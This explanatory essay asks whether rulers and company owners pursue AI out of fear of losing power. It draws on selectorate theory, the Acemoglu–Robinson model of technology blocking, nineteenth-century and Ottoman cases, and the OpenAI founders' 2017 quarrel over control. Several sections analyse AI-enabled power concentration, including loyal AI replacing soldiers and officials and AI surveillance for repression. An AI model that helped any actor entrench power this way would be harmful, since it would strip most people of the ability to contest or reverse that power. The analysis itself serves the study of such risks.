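# Elite fear of losing control as a motive for pursuing AI, and the question of who steers it

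## Whom rulers and owners depend on, and what AI could change

Political leaders and company owners depend on other people to stay in power. A president needs soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out decisions, and citizens who work and pay tax. A chief executive needs a board, senior managers, staff and customers. Leaders fall when enough of these people withdraw their support together. Artificial intelligence (AI) could loosen this dependence by doing work that leaders now need people to do. Fear of losing power may therefore be one reason why governments, company leaders and other powerful actors want AI.

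The elite here means the small group whose decisions carry the most weight in a state, an economy or a company. An incumbent is a person or group that holds power and could lose it. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the mental work, and eventually the physical work, that rulers and owners now need people for. Power concentration means that decision-making power moves into fewer hands. Entrenchment means using the power one has to become harder to remove, as when a president abolishes term limits or a founder gives his own shares ten votes each.

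Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber. An actor has power if it can get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme only if AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people and the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can contest or reverse it. A president who uses AI to get round his own cabinet has concentrated power but falls far short of this definition of extreme, though his case matters just as much for a question about motives.

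### Three ways to lose power

A leader can fall to mass movements, rivals inside the existing political order, or foreign enemies (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, 2008). The public can remove a leader by revolt in a dictatorship and by election in a democracy. (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would count a challenger who wins an election as a rival within the order, but the voters remove the leader.) Insiders can remove a leader through a coup, a party leadership vote or a boardroom dismissal. For a company, the equivalent of a foreign enemy is a commercial rival. A firm that loses its market may soon lose its chief executive or its independence.

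The main threat to dictators has usually come from the people closest to them. Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted how dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power. Roughly two thirds left by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, which works out to something like 45% of all the dictators in the count. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a comparative study of coup leaders, cites two other datasets that support this. In one, coups account for 246 of 374 irregular exits, or 66%. In the other, they account for about a third of all exits from autocratic office, which is lower than Svolik's share but still more than any other route.

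Those totals draw heavily on the Cold War, and the pattern has since changed. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that the share of autocrats who left through revolt tripled after the Cold War, from 4% to 12%, and reached one in four between 2010 and 2012, according to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*. Those last three years are weak evidence of a trend because they include the Arab uprisings. The evidence for a decline in coups covers more years. According to a passage quoted in The Dish's *It's A Revolutionary Era After All* (2014), coups accounted for up to half of all ousters in the 1960s and 1970s and under 10% in the decade before the analysis.

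Fear of losing power does not always lead a ruler to tighten control, because giving something up is sometimes safer. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, estimated the risks of revolution and of coup from factors such as the leader's health, and used those estimates to test how institutions respond. They argue that leaders liberalize when the masses are the greater danger and become more autocratic when the danger comes from elites.

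### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith developed with James Morrow and Randolph Siverson, is the best-known account of what leaders give away and to whom. It divides any society into four nested groups. The residents are everyone. The selectorate consists of residents who have some say in choosing the leader and some chance of being among the leader's supporters. The winning coalition consists of members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader, or a small leadership, is at the centre.

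The groups vary enormously in size. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the choice of a successor fell to 197 barons and the pope, according to *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001). Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was about 43% of the voters. The official rules can also mislead about whom a ruler depends on. Iraq under Saddam Hussein had universal suffrage, so its selectorate was huge, but Saddam's survival depended on the Republican Guard and his own kinsmen.

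A leader can reward supporters with private goods that only they enjoy, such as licences, bribes and immunity from the law, or with public goods that everybody enjoys, such as roads, courts and public health. The choice depends on how many supporters the leader needs. Suppose the ruler of a country of 1,000 residents has 100 coins to spend each year. A clean-water system costs all 100 and is worth one coin to each resident, or 1,000 coins in total. If the ruler depends on ten people, he can give each of them 10 coins instead. They prefer the coins, and if he builds the waterworks anyway, he will lose them to the first rival who offers cash. If he depends on 500 people, the same money comes to only a fifth of a coin each. They prefer the water, so he builds the waterworks to stay in power.

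The numbers are made up, but the set-up follows teaching slides from the University of Chicago (2023). A public good that costs *p* and is worth one unit to each of *N* residents is good policy whenever *N* is greater than *p*. A ruler's coalition of size *W* prefers it to an equal sum in cash only when *W* is greater than *p*. In the example, the coalition must have more than 100 members to prefer the public good.

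The ruler also need not spend all 100 coins, because defecting is risky. Suppose a rival offers each of the ten insiders 10 coins for the first year, which is the most he could raise. He cannot credibly promise to keep them afterwards, because once in office he will want people he trusts. If all 1,000 residents are eligible for the ten places, each defector has a 1% chance of a permanent one. Suppose also that an insider looks two years ahead, counts both years equally and expects the new ruler to pay the same as the current one. He then compares 10 coins now and almost nothing next year with two years of his present pay. A little over 5 coins a year is enough to stop him defecting, which leaves the ruler nearly half the budget. If only 20 people were eligible, a defector would have a 50% chance of staying on, and the ruler would have to pay each insider about 6.7 coins a year. According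 to the theory, this is why a leader who cares only about staying in office wants a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify that arrangement with rigged elections under universal suffrage.

The calculation assumes that the insiders' places are safe, but under many dictators they are not. In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) reworked the model for rulers who purge their own circle, as Stalin and Mao did. When insiders are just as unsure of their future under the incumbent as under a challenger, the incumbent can no longer pay them less than the challenger would and must match the challenger's best offer. In the example, he would have to hand over all 100 coins.

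All of this applies to other organizations as well as states. In the Harvard Growth Lab talk *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), Bueno de Mesquita said that he and his colleagues think of all organizations as nested groups and have studied corporations in the same way. Shareholders are a company's selectorate, and its winning coalition is whatever combination of votes and directors keeps the chief executive in place. A founder who personally holds most of the votes has a winning coalition of about one person.

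The theory has some support from a laboratory experiment, but evidence from real countries is less clear. In the experiment, reported in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2017), leaders divided winnings within their groups before standing for re-selection. Leaders who needed many supporters relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to target individuals with private ones. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticized the theory's original statistical tests in 2008. In the abstract of their reply, the theory's originators conceded a fault in how they had handled control variables but stood by the link between coalition size and public goods. Part of the difficulty is that coalition size is hard to distinguish from democracy in general. By the originators' own figures, the correlation between the two measures is 0.9995 at the extremes and 0.63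 in between, so evidence that coalition size matters in its own right has to come mostly from the middle cases.

### What AI could change

If leaders reward supporters because they need them, a technology that does the supporters' work changes that relationship. Stead and Hobbs describe mechanisms that closely match the three threats. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company heads have needed boards and executives, but loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's will without them. Ordinary people have had leverage through their labour, spending, military service and cooperation with government, and automation could weaken each of these. Foreign or commercial pressure has often brought leaders down, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI could leave rivals too far behind to exert any.

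*Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the research group EuroSafeAI, argues that seizing or holding power used to require the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who could refuse an order and officials who could stall. Rulers have long faced what scholars call the guardianship dilemma: a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Machines that reliably obeyed one person would seem to offer a way out of this dilemma.

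So far, large projects have needed many people, and someone has had to persuade or pay each of them. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. In the terms of selectorate theory, AI could shrink the winning coalition, perhaps to fewer people than any autocrat has ever relied on.

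A ruler who replaces his officials with AI systems still needs someone to supply the machines, so he may only be shifting his dependence from officials to suppliers. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

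AI in late 2026 did not yet meet the definition of advanced AI given above. It was furthest from doing so in physical work, and the EuroSafeAI essay has to assume that robotics is solved for its argument to apply to most jobs. In some mental work, AI already outperformed skilled people. The same essay cites a UK government study in which AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers and persuaders. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do everything humans do vary widely. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human *tasks* by 2047, but a 50% chance that it could do all human *occupations* only by 2116. Several heads of AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years.

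80,000 Hours also lists reasons why power might stay spread out. More companies might build equally good models, laggards might catch up, and cheap access to strong AI could even out differences between people. It adds that preventing extreme concentration is in the interest of most people who are powerful today, since they could lose out. This gives reason to doubt that all elites want AI. A ruler who expects a technology to strengthen his opponents has reason to block it, a tendency economists call the political replacement effect.

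### The claim as a chain

The idea that elites pursue AI out of fear of losing control breaks down into five steps:

1. Incumbents depend on other people.
2. They fear that these people will withdraw their support.
3. AI can replace those people or control them.
4. Incumbents therefore pursue AI.
5. Their position becomes harder to challenge.

Rulers' and owners' fear of losing control, and their decision to pursue AI because of it, concern motive. Their dependence on other people, AI's power to replace or control those people, and the security that results concern capability, and can exist whatever anyone intends. A dictator may buy a surveillance system because he fears his own citizens and find that it flags the wrong people, which leaves him with the motive but not the capability. The reverse is at least as likely. A company that automates its offices to save on wages may end up with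 far fewer employees able to say no to its owner, though nobody planned it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, argued in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that gradual changes, such as rising inequality and a declining ability to understand the world, could be as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power.

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders put their own political survival first and predicts what such leaders would do, so a successful prediction is at best indirect evidence of what they want. The moderator of the 2022 talk objected that this leaves little room for leaders who sincerely want to open up their countries. Earlier in the talk, answering a question about East Asia's fast-growing economies, the theorists had said that even a leader who wants only to stay in power will sometimes widen the coalition to head off an expected uprising, and had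 named Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as the classic case. If they are right, a selfish leader and a public-spirited one can behave the same way.

In the same talk, Bueno de Mesquita said that sensible leaders act on threats before they materialize, and that a coup that actually happens means the leader made a mistake. If so, fear is also hard to observe because the absence of unrest is weak evidence that a leader isn't afraid. An incumbent might buy AI for his own protection in a quiet year.

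### Other reasons to want AI

At least five motives other than fear of losing power could explain why governments and companies pursue AI. A government may want AI for national security, to keep foreign states from getting ahead, or for economic growth. A company may want profit. Either may want prestige, as governments once did from space programmes. Some leaders may want AI to benefit the public, for example through better medicine or cheaper services.

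These motives should lead to somewhat different behaviour. A leader worried about foreign armies should put AI into weapons and foreign intelligence, however secure his own position. One who wants growth should spread it widely, including to independent businesses that a frightened ruler would rather keep weak. A profit-seeking company should sell to an incumbent's opponents as readily as to the incumbent, while a leader who wants prestige should favour whatever makes the best display. Concern for the public should make a leader more willing to accept oversight that could remove him from office. An incumbent driven by fear should use AI early to guard himself, watch insiders and police citizens, and should give up some growth or profit to keep it out of other hands. That sacrifice is probably the clearest sign of fear, because the other motives give little reason for it.

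Real decisions will mix several of these. National security is the hardest to separate from fear, since defeat by a foreign rival is one way to lose office. 80,000 Hours' profile illustrates this with an invented scenario in which the US government, afraid that China will overtake it, merges the country's AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and company executives. Within a few years, those executives quietly steer most major decisions, so the government has weakened its own hold on power.

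## When fear of losing power makes rulers adopt a technology, and when it makes them block it

Fear of losing power can make a ruler want a technology, or want to keep it out of the country. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson named the political replacement effect and worked out when it should prevail. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), they begin by asking why some European monarchs of the early nineteenth century resisted factories and railways, even though a ruler can collect more tax from a richer country and prosperity should please his subjects too.

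### The Acemoglu–Robinson model

The players are the citizens, the ruler in office and a supply of would-be rulers. Each period runs in the same order:

1. The ruler decides whether to adopt a technology. It costs nothing and multiplies the country's output by α, a number above 1.
2. Everyone learns how costly it would be to remove him.
3. The citizens keep him or replace him.
4. If they replace him, the newcomer makes his own decision about the technology, and he always adopts it.
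5. Whoever holds power collects taxes, up to the rate at which people would switch to work he cannot tax.

Everybody wants as much income as possible over time, and a ruler who loses office gets nothing from then on.

The cost of removing the ruler is partly random, and it can be negative if he is so incompetent that the country gains by getting rid of him. As a share of output, it averages µ if he adopts the technology and γµ if he blocks it. Here µ is the ruler's built-in advantage over a challenger once he has adopted the technology, and γ, which is at least 1, is how many times larger that advantage is if he blocks it.

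Acemoglu and Robinson offer three reasons why a new technology might make a ruler easier to remove. First, it may enrich his rivals, as industry enriched the middle classes. Second, it may leave him unsure where to expect trouble. A ruler with ten battalions who knows that only two of his ten provinces are restless can station five in each. If any province might revolt after industrialization, he can station only one in each. The third reason is selection, since a ruler who has survived so far probably suits present conditions but may not suit new ones.

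Citizens want the extra output, so they punish a ruler who blocks it. They remove one who has adopted the technology only if removing him costs less than nothing. They remove one who has blocked it whenever the cost is below α − 1, the gain they can expect from a successor. With the paper's assumptions about luck, the ruler's chances of survival are:

- ½ + µ if he adopts
- ½ + γµ − (α − 1) if he blocks

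Anything below 0 counts as 0, and anything above 1 as 1. He adopts if α times the first chance is at least the second.

As an invented example, suppose the technology raises output by 10% and γ is 2.5. A ruler with no built-in advantage (µ = 0) has a 50% chance of staying in power if he adopts and 40% if he blocks, so he adopts. A ruler with a very large advantage (µ = 0.5) is certain to stay in power either way, so he adopts and takes the extra output. But a ruler in between (µ = 0.2) has a 70% chance if he adopts and 90% if he blocks. He blocks, because his expected payoff is 0.9 if he blocks and only 0.77 (1.1 × 0.7) if he adopts. With these figures, every ruler with µ between about 0.11 and 0.41 blocks.

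A ruler is therefore most likely to block a technology when political competition is limited but his power is still under threat, because he has an advantage worth keeping and a real chance of losing it. Under fierce competition, he has little advantage to protect, and the citizens will remove him if he holds the country back. A ruler whom nobody can remove has no reason to fear change.

Someone who cared only about total output would always adopt the technology, so blocking it makes the country as a whole worse off. The citizens would gain enough to compensate the ruler for losing office, but they cannot credibly promise to pay him once he has no power over them. Acemoglu and Robinson think losing power matters more than losing money, because a group that kept its power could tax the winners to make up its losses. Britain's landowners, for example, stayed in power and put up with industry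 even though it lowered the value of their land.

A ruler is more likely to block a technology when he has more to lose from being removed. In an extended version of the model, he also draws a fixed income from holding office, such as rents from feudal estates. This income does not grow with the technology, so it adds to what he could lose but not to what he could gain. An educated workforce makes blocking less likely because it makes the new industries more productive. But education may also help people organize against the ruler, so one who blocks factories for fear of losing power may neglect schools for the same reason.

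A foreign threat makes blocking less likely. A more advanced state may invade and depose the ruler, and extra output lowers the chance that the invasion will succeed. In the model, the threat of invasion can at most make the 10% gain count twice. For the ruler in the middle, that gives 1.21 × 0.7, or about 0.85, which is still less than 0.9, so he keeps blocking despite the threat.

### A simplified example

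As a rough rule, a ruler adopts a technology if it raises the product of his chance of staying in power and the value of power to him. The figures in the table are illustrative and don't come from Acemoglu and Robinson.

| Situation | Status quo | With the technology | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrialization, ruler at some risk | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.6 × 120 = 72 | Blocks |
| The same, with a foreign rival | 0.55 × 100 = 55 | 0.6 × 120 = 72 | Adopts |
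| Industrialization, firmly entrenched ruler | 0.98 × 100 = 98 | 0.96 × 120 = 115.2 | Adopts |
| AI for repression, ruler at some risk | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 | Adopts |

In the first row, industrialization would make power worth 20% more but cut the ruler's chance of keeping it by a quarter. In the second row, a foreign rival makes blocking industrialization worse for the ruler without making industrialization any safer. The entrenched ruler in the third row accepts a two-point drop in his chance of keeping power in exchange for a much larger income. He would block industrialization only if he also drew a very large fixed income, more than 860, from something like mines or estates.

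The last row falls outside Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which a technology always raises output and never adds to the ruler's built-in advantage. AI for repression lowers output and adds to that advantage. It might help him identify which provinces are restless, so that he could concentrate his battalions again. He adopts it even though it makes the country poorer. Whether AI reduces unrest by anything like this much is an empirical question, but the effect does have to be sizeable, because the system is worth its cost to the ruler only if his chance of survival with it is at least about 84%.

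The entrenched ruler would turn the same system down because, even if it made him invulnerable, he would end up with 95 instead of 98. So in this example, the ruler who buys AI to protect himself is the same one who blocks industrialization. A ruler who could have both benefits at once, with a survival chance of 0.9 and power worth 120, would end up with 108 and face no dilemma. We couldn't tell from his decision to adopt whether he was afraid.

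### Railways and factories in Austria, Russia and Japan

Acemoglu and Robinson test their model on the nineteenth century, and their clearest case of blocking is Emperor Francis I of Austria. According to the historian Jerome Blum, whom they quote, Francis turned down plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Another historian, Herman Freudenberger, writes that Francis and his senior officials preferred to keep the population on the land because they expected industry to create a working class that would carry revolutionary ideas. These accounts provide evidence of motive that slow growth alone would not, since slow growth could have many causes.

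Under Nicholas I (1825–1855), Russian officials feared that factories would gather rebellious workers in the cities and that railways would let them move about. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), an earlier and longer draft of the same paper, adds that Nicholas's finance minister, Count Kankrin, rejected railways for encouraging "frequent and useless travel". After Russia lost the Crimean War, Alexander II freed the serfs, reformed the courts and began building railways on a large scale. The old fears proved justified when the new industrial workers went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and helped bring about the revolution of 1905.

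Russia is a weaker example of a ruler blocking technology than it looks, because Nicholas I was slow and suspicious about railways but did not refuse them outright. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line under him, but a short line from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and the long line to Moscow, which Nicholas himself ordered, opened in 1851.

Japan is the main case of a foreign threat producing adoption. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled until 1868, banned overseas trade almost entirely. After Britain defeated China in 1842 and an American fleet sailed into Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's leaders began what historians call defensive modernization, adopting foreign technology and institutions to resist foreign powers. This began before the Meiji Restoration of 1868 brought new men to power, and the historian Philip Curtin thinks either side in the brief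 civil war would have continued it. The shogunate did not survive. Its last rulers were in danger whether or not they modernized, much like the ruler in the second row of the table, who adopts and still has a 40% chance of losing office.

Acemoglu and Robinson call their readings "necessarily speculative" and ask for proper statistical work. The biggest difficulty in testing their theory this way is that they have no independent measure of how secure a ruling group felt. They class the British and (after about 1850) the German aristocracy as secure, and the Russian and Austrian monarchies as insecure, although the tsar appointed every minister himself and no parliament could stop him. In the draft they ask why the elites of China and the Ottoman Empire, who also look entrenched, resisted change. They answer that these elites had more to lose from change than others, or were less secure than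 they seemed. Both may be true, but a theory that allows either explanation is hard to refute.

The model can also explain Austria's change of course in more than one way. The change followed the revolution of 1848, which Acemoglu and Robinson mention alongside the Crimean defeat when they introduce external threats. But 1848 was an uprising at home, so it could equally have changed policy by weakening the monarchy's built-in advantage.

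Other explanations compete with the political one. Austria and Russia had poorly educated workforces, which would have slowed industry under any government. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that both countries industrialized quickly once the political barriers fell. They acknowledge much controversy about China. Kenneth Pomeranz, one of the revisionist historians they cite, attributes much of Europe's lead to accessible coal and the resources of the Americas, which would make rulers' fear a smaller part of the explanation. The economic results also don't divide neatly between countries whose rulers blocked industry and those whose rulers adopted it. Russia and Japan both stood at 20 in 1913 on the index of industrialization per head that the paper uses, which sets Britain in 1900 at 100.

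### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

The Ottoman sultans are often said to have banned the printing press out of fear. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) offers a political explanation for why the first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script, came nearly three centuries after the invention of movable type in Europe.

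They argue that printing threatened the religious scholars who helped keep the sultan in power. These scholars taught largely by word of mouth, gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name and ruled on what taxes he could lawfully collect. In the sixteenth century the chief jurist Ebussuud ruled that a tithe, nominally a tenth of the harvest, could be as high as half. Widely available books would have let people learn without the scholars, weakening their authority. The sultan would then have found it harder to collect taxes, even if printing had made the country richer.

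The same rulers adopted firearms quickly, so a general dislike of novelty cannot explain why they held back the printing press. The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, were using them. Guns won territory and made soldiers, who collected many of the taxes, more effective at home. By the eighteenth century the religious establishment had lost much of its reputation through corruption and nepotism, while local notables had become more useful to the sultan. Coşgel and colleagues think this is why he could risk licensing a press in 1726.

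However, the Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. In the usual story, Bayezid II banned printing by decree in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, on pain of death, but nobody has produced either decree. Coşgel and colleagues report these doubts but infer some severe restriction from the promise in the eighteenth-century permit that printing would "not again be hidden", and from the lack of earlier books printed in Arabic script within the empire. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Nineteenth-century Ottomans then took it up, and twentieth-century historians treated it as settled. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that Europeans were looking for an explanation of supposed Ottoman inadequacy, and that the available sources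 don't support a ban.

If she is right, the sultans may not have blocked printing at all. Perhaps few people wanted printed books. Historians generally put Ottoman literacy at 2–3% even around 1800, and the new industry produced only 33 books between the permit and the end of the eighteenth century. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, describes the first Turkish press as an accident in a society that was not ready for it, and dates the real beginning of printing in Turkish and Arabic to the nineteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues answer that printing would still have raised output, though by less than in Europe. The 33 books do not settle the matter, because continuing regulation could explain the low number as easily as weak demand. The Ottoman press therefore illustrates well how a ruler might reason, but it is poor evidence that any sultan reasoned that way.

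### Adopting a technology while restricting everyone else

Rulers can also acquire a technology for themselves and limit what everyone else may do with it, which can be called selective adoption. Suppose the ruler in the first row of the table could industrialize through a few loyal firms. If this gave him a survival chance of 0.78 and made power worth 112, he would score about 87, more than he gets from blocking (80) or from industrializing freely (72).

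Coşgel and colleagues build this option into their model. Let θ be the productivity of a technology's permitted uses, starting from 1 for no use. Let *c* be the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy, positive if it strengthens legitimacy and negative if it weakens it. (The paper writes γ for *c*, but γ already has another meaning here.) The ruler's revenue is then proportional to θ × e^(*c*θ), where θ is the size of the economy he can tax and e^(*c*θ) is how much of it he can collect.

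If free use would double output, θ could go up to 2. When the damage to legitimacy is slight, with *c* above −0.5, the ruler does best to allow every use. When it is severe, with *c* below −1, he bans the technology. Between those values, he allows uses up to θ = −1/*c* and forbids the rest. With *c* at −0.7, the limit is about 1.43, and his revenue is around 6% higher than under a ban and 7% higher than under free use. Firearms in the army would have a positive *c*, because they made the sultan stronger as well as richer.

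Several examples of Ottoman policy do not depend on the disputed decrees. Jewish printers set up a press in Istanbul in 1493 and Armenians did so in the 1560s, each printing in their own alphabet. The licence of 1726 gave two men the exclusive right to print in Turkish, excluded religious subjects and required a committee of scholars to check the texts. The conference abstract *Regulating the Literary Space* reports that presses were still confined to the bureaucracy at the beginning of the nineteenth century. The central government also wanted to control how far firearms spread in the countryside.

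Other states did much the same. A historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson describes early nineteenth-century Prussia as interested only in industry "with military utility". Meiji Japan broke the power of the great regional lords and left much of its industry to a few wealthy families close to the government. It also copied a Prussian constitution that reserved the upper house largely for the ruling elite. These measures let Japan industrialize without creating many new centres of power. China's rules for chatbots are a current example of how a state can promote a technology while limiting its uses.

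Enforcing a restriction costs money, which affects the restrictions a ruler chooses. Coşgel and colleagues point out that a ban on a script is cheaper to enforce than a ban on particular titles, because inspectors do not have to read the books. European princes found control harder because printers could move to the next state. AI could resemble either case. A government can control access fairly easily while the strongest models run in a few large data centres, but control becomes much harder once people can download comparable models and run them on their own machines.

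### What the model leaves out

The ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model knows how much a technology will add to output and how far it will weaken him, but real rulers have to guess. Francis I refused a railway to keep revolution away, and revolution came in 1848 anyway. A ruler might also buy AI for repression because he expects it to raise his chance of survival from 80% to 90%. If it leaves that chance at 80%, his expected payoff falls from 80 to 76 (0.8 × 95). Someone selling him the system has an incentive to quote the higher chance.

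The model also represents the government as one person. In practice, a ruler may want a technology that his generals or ministers would block, and the outcome then depends on which of them can remove the others. Sultan Selim III, who came to the throne in 1789, tried to reform the Ottoman army, taxation and economy, partly because Russia threatened the empire. The janissaries, the leading religious judge and other powerful groups felt threatened by the programme and deposed him in 1807. Reform resumed in 1826 under Mahmud II, who at least partly defeated the janissaries. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their approach needs a theory of how elites form coalitions, especially to explain Germany, where the aristocracy owed its security to an alliance with industrialists.

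A stronger army would have protected Selim from Russia, but his attempt to build one turned his own soldiers against him. A single probability of survival doesn't show that a reform can reduce one threat while increasing another. Suppose a ruler has a 90% chance of surviving a popular revolt and, independently, a 90% chance of surviving a coup, which gives him an 81% chance of surviving both. An AI surveillance system raises the first figure to 99%. But the security chief who runs it can now see everyone's messages, including the ruler's, which lowers the ruler's chance of surviving a coup to 80%. His overall chance falls to about 79%, even though the system works as intended against the public.

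## What governments and company founders have said about their motives

The case that Francis I blocked railways out of fear rests largely on what historians report him saying. Similar records exist for AI. Governments have published strategies, and a lawsuit has revealed private emails in which OpenAI's founders argued about who should control the technology.

These sources differ in what they can show about motives. Officials write strategy documents for legislators, companies, allies and rivals, so the documents mostly show which reasons officials expect to persuade those readers. Few governments would tell those readers that they fear their own citizens, so their silence on the point proves little. People are more candid in private letters because they don't expect strangers to read them. But they also bargain and flatter in private, and in a lawsuit each side picks the letters that help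 it. Witnesses testify under oath and face cross-examination, but they often have a great deal at stake and are recalling events from years earlier. Conduct that requires a sacrifice is the hardest evidence to fake, but a single act can serve several purposes.

### Three different fears

Someone who worries about who will control AI may fear losing their own position, a rival gaining control, or nobody controlling the AI because it pursues its own goals. People easily merge these fears. Each can be a reason to build AI quickly and guard it closely.

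The fears differ in what would relieve them. Suppose a company founder learns that a neutral institution he trusts is about to build highly capable AI safely, which will make his own company worthless. He should be relieved if he feared a rival or an uncontrolled AI, but more worried if he feared for his position. Nobody faces a choice quite this clear, but OpenAI's founders came fairly close in 2017.

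### Why the founders started OpenAI

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that he therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Google owned DeepMind, which many people considered the leading AI laboratory. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

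In an email a month later, Altman proposed using AI for "individual empowerment" and said the safest future was one in which many people have it. But he also suggested that five people, including Musk, Bill Gates and himself, govern the project. They would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" whenever the answer wasn't obvious.

Musk's fear of DeepMind seems to have been real. In February 2016 he told a colleague that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote to an aide that he and the other founders had created OpenAI to keep AI out of the hands of any one company or person.

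In 2015 the founders were challenging Google, the incumbent, and had no position in AI to lose, so none of this is evidence that they were afraid of losing power. Fear of a rival and ordinary ambition each explain what they did. Musk could have worried about what Google's AI would do to his other companies, but he doesn't raise that in these messages.

Founders also expressed fear of uncontrolled AI. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, though sharing its research was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

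### The quarrel over control in 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided they needed far more money. Sutskever estimated that they could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of mental work, with less than $10 billion of hardware. A charity was unlikely to raise that much. They agreed to set up a for-profit company and then fell out over who would run it.

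Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to him on 28 August with seven questions that Sutskever and the co-founder Greg Brockman still wanted to settle. The two men asked whether Musk required absolute control, and whether others could at least overrule him if everyone else disagreed. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They wanted a guarantee that power over the company would be distributed after the first two or three years, whatever happened to the three of them. They seem to have been willing to let Musk dominate the company at the start, as long as this was temporary.

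In the post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, OpenAI (2024) reports that Musk demanded majority equity, absolute control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI was defending itself against his lawsuit when it published the post, and it chose which emails to include. But in one message it included, Zilis told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning between 50% and 60%. She was close to Musk, so her message is better evidence than OpenAI's summary. The technology news site The Decoder, also relying on OpenAI's account, reports that he wanted initial control of the board, so he may have been willing to share control later.

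On 20 September, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their warning to Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that Musk had said he didn't want this, but that the negotiations had shown them absolute control was extremely important to him. They also wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", in a line that Futurism used as the headline of *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*.

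According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Sutskever and Brockman reminded Musk in an email that he had worried about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, creating the kind of dictatorship they were warning him about. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him why the CEO title mattered so much to him and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk called the email "the final straw" and told Sutskever and Brockman either to start something of their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Zilis reported that Altman admitted he had lost much of their trust.

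Sutskever and Brockman had an interest of their own, since minority owners have little say under a majority owner who is also chief executive. But their stated fear is fairly believable, because they had offered to accept this arrangement for a few years and then turned down a wealthy backer to get a limit on his control.

Musk's motives are harder to read. If he had feared only DeepMind, he should have accepted shared control of a company that could compete with it. Instead he let the deal collapse, and in January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was certain to fail unless it merged into Tesla, his car company. He resigned as co-chair the next month. Yet in December 2018 he was still urging them to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it", which suggests he cared about more than his own control. Perhaps he sincerely feared DeepMind and trusted only himself to stop it.

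### What the court decided

Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves and "stole a charity" when OpenAI took on a for-profit arm. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, a nine-person jury in Oakland found that he had waited too long to sue, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its advisory verdict (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

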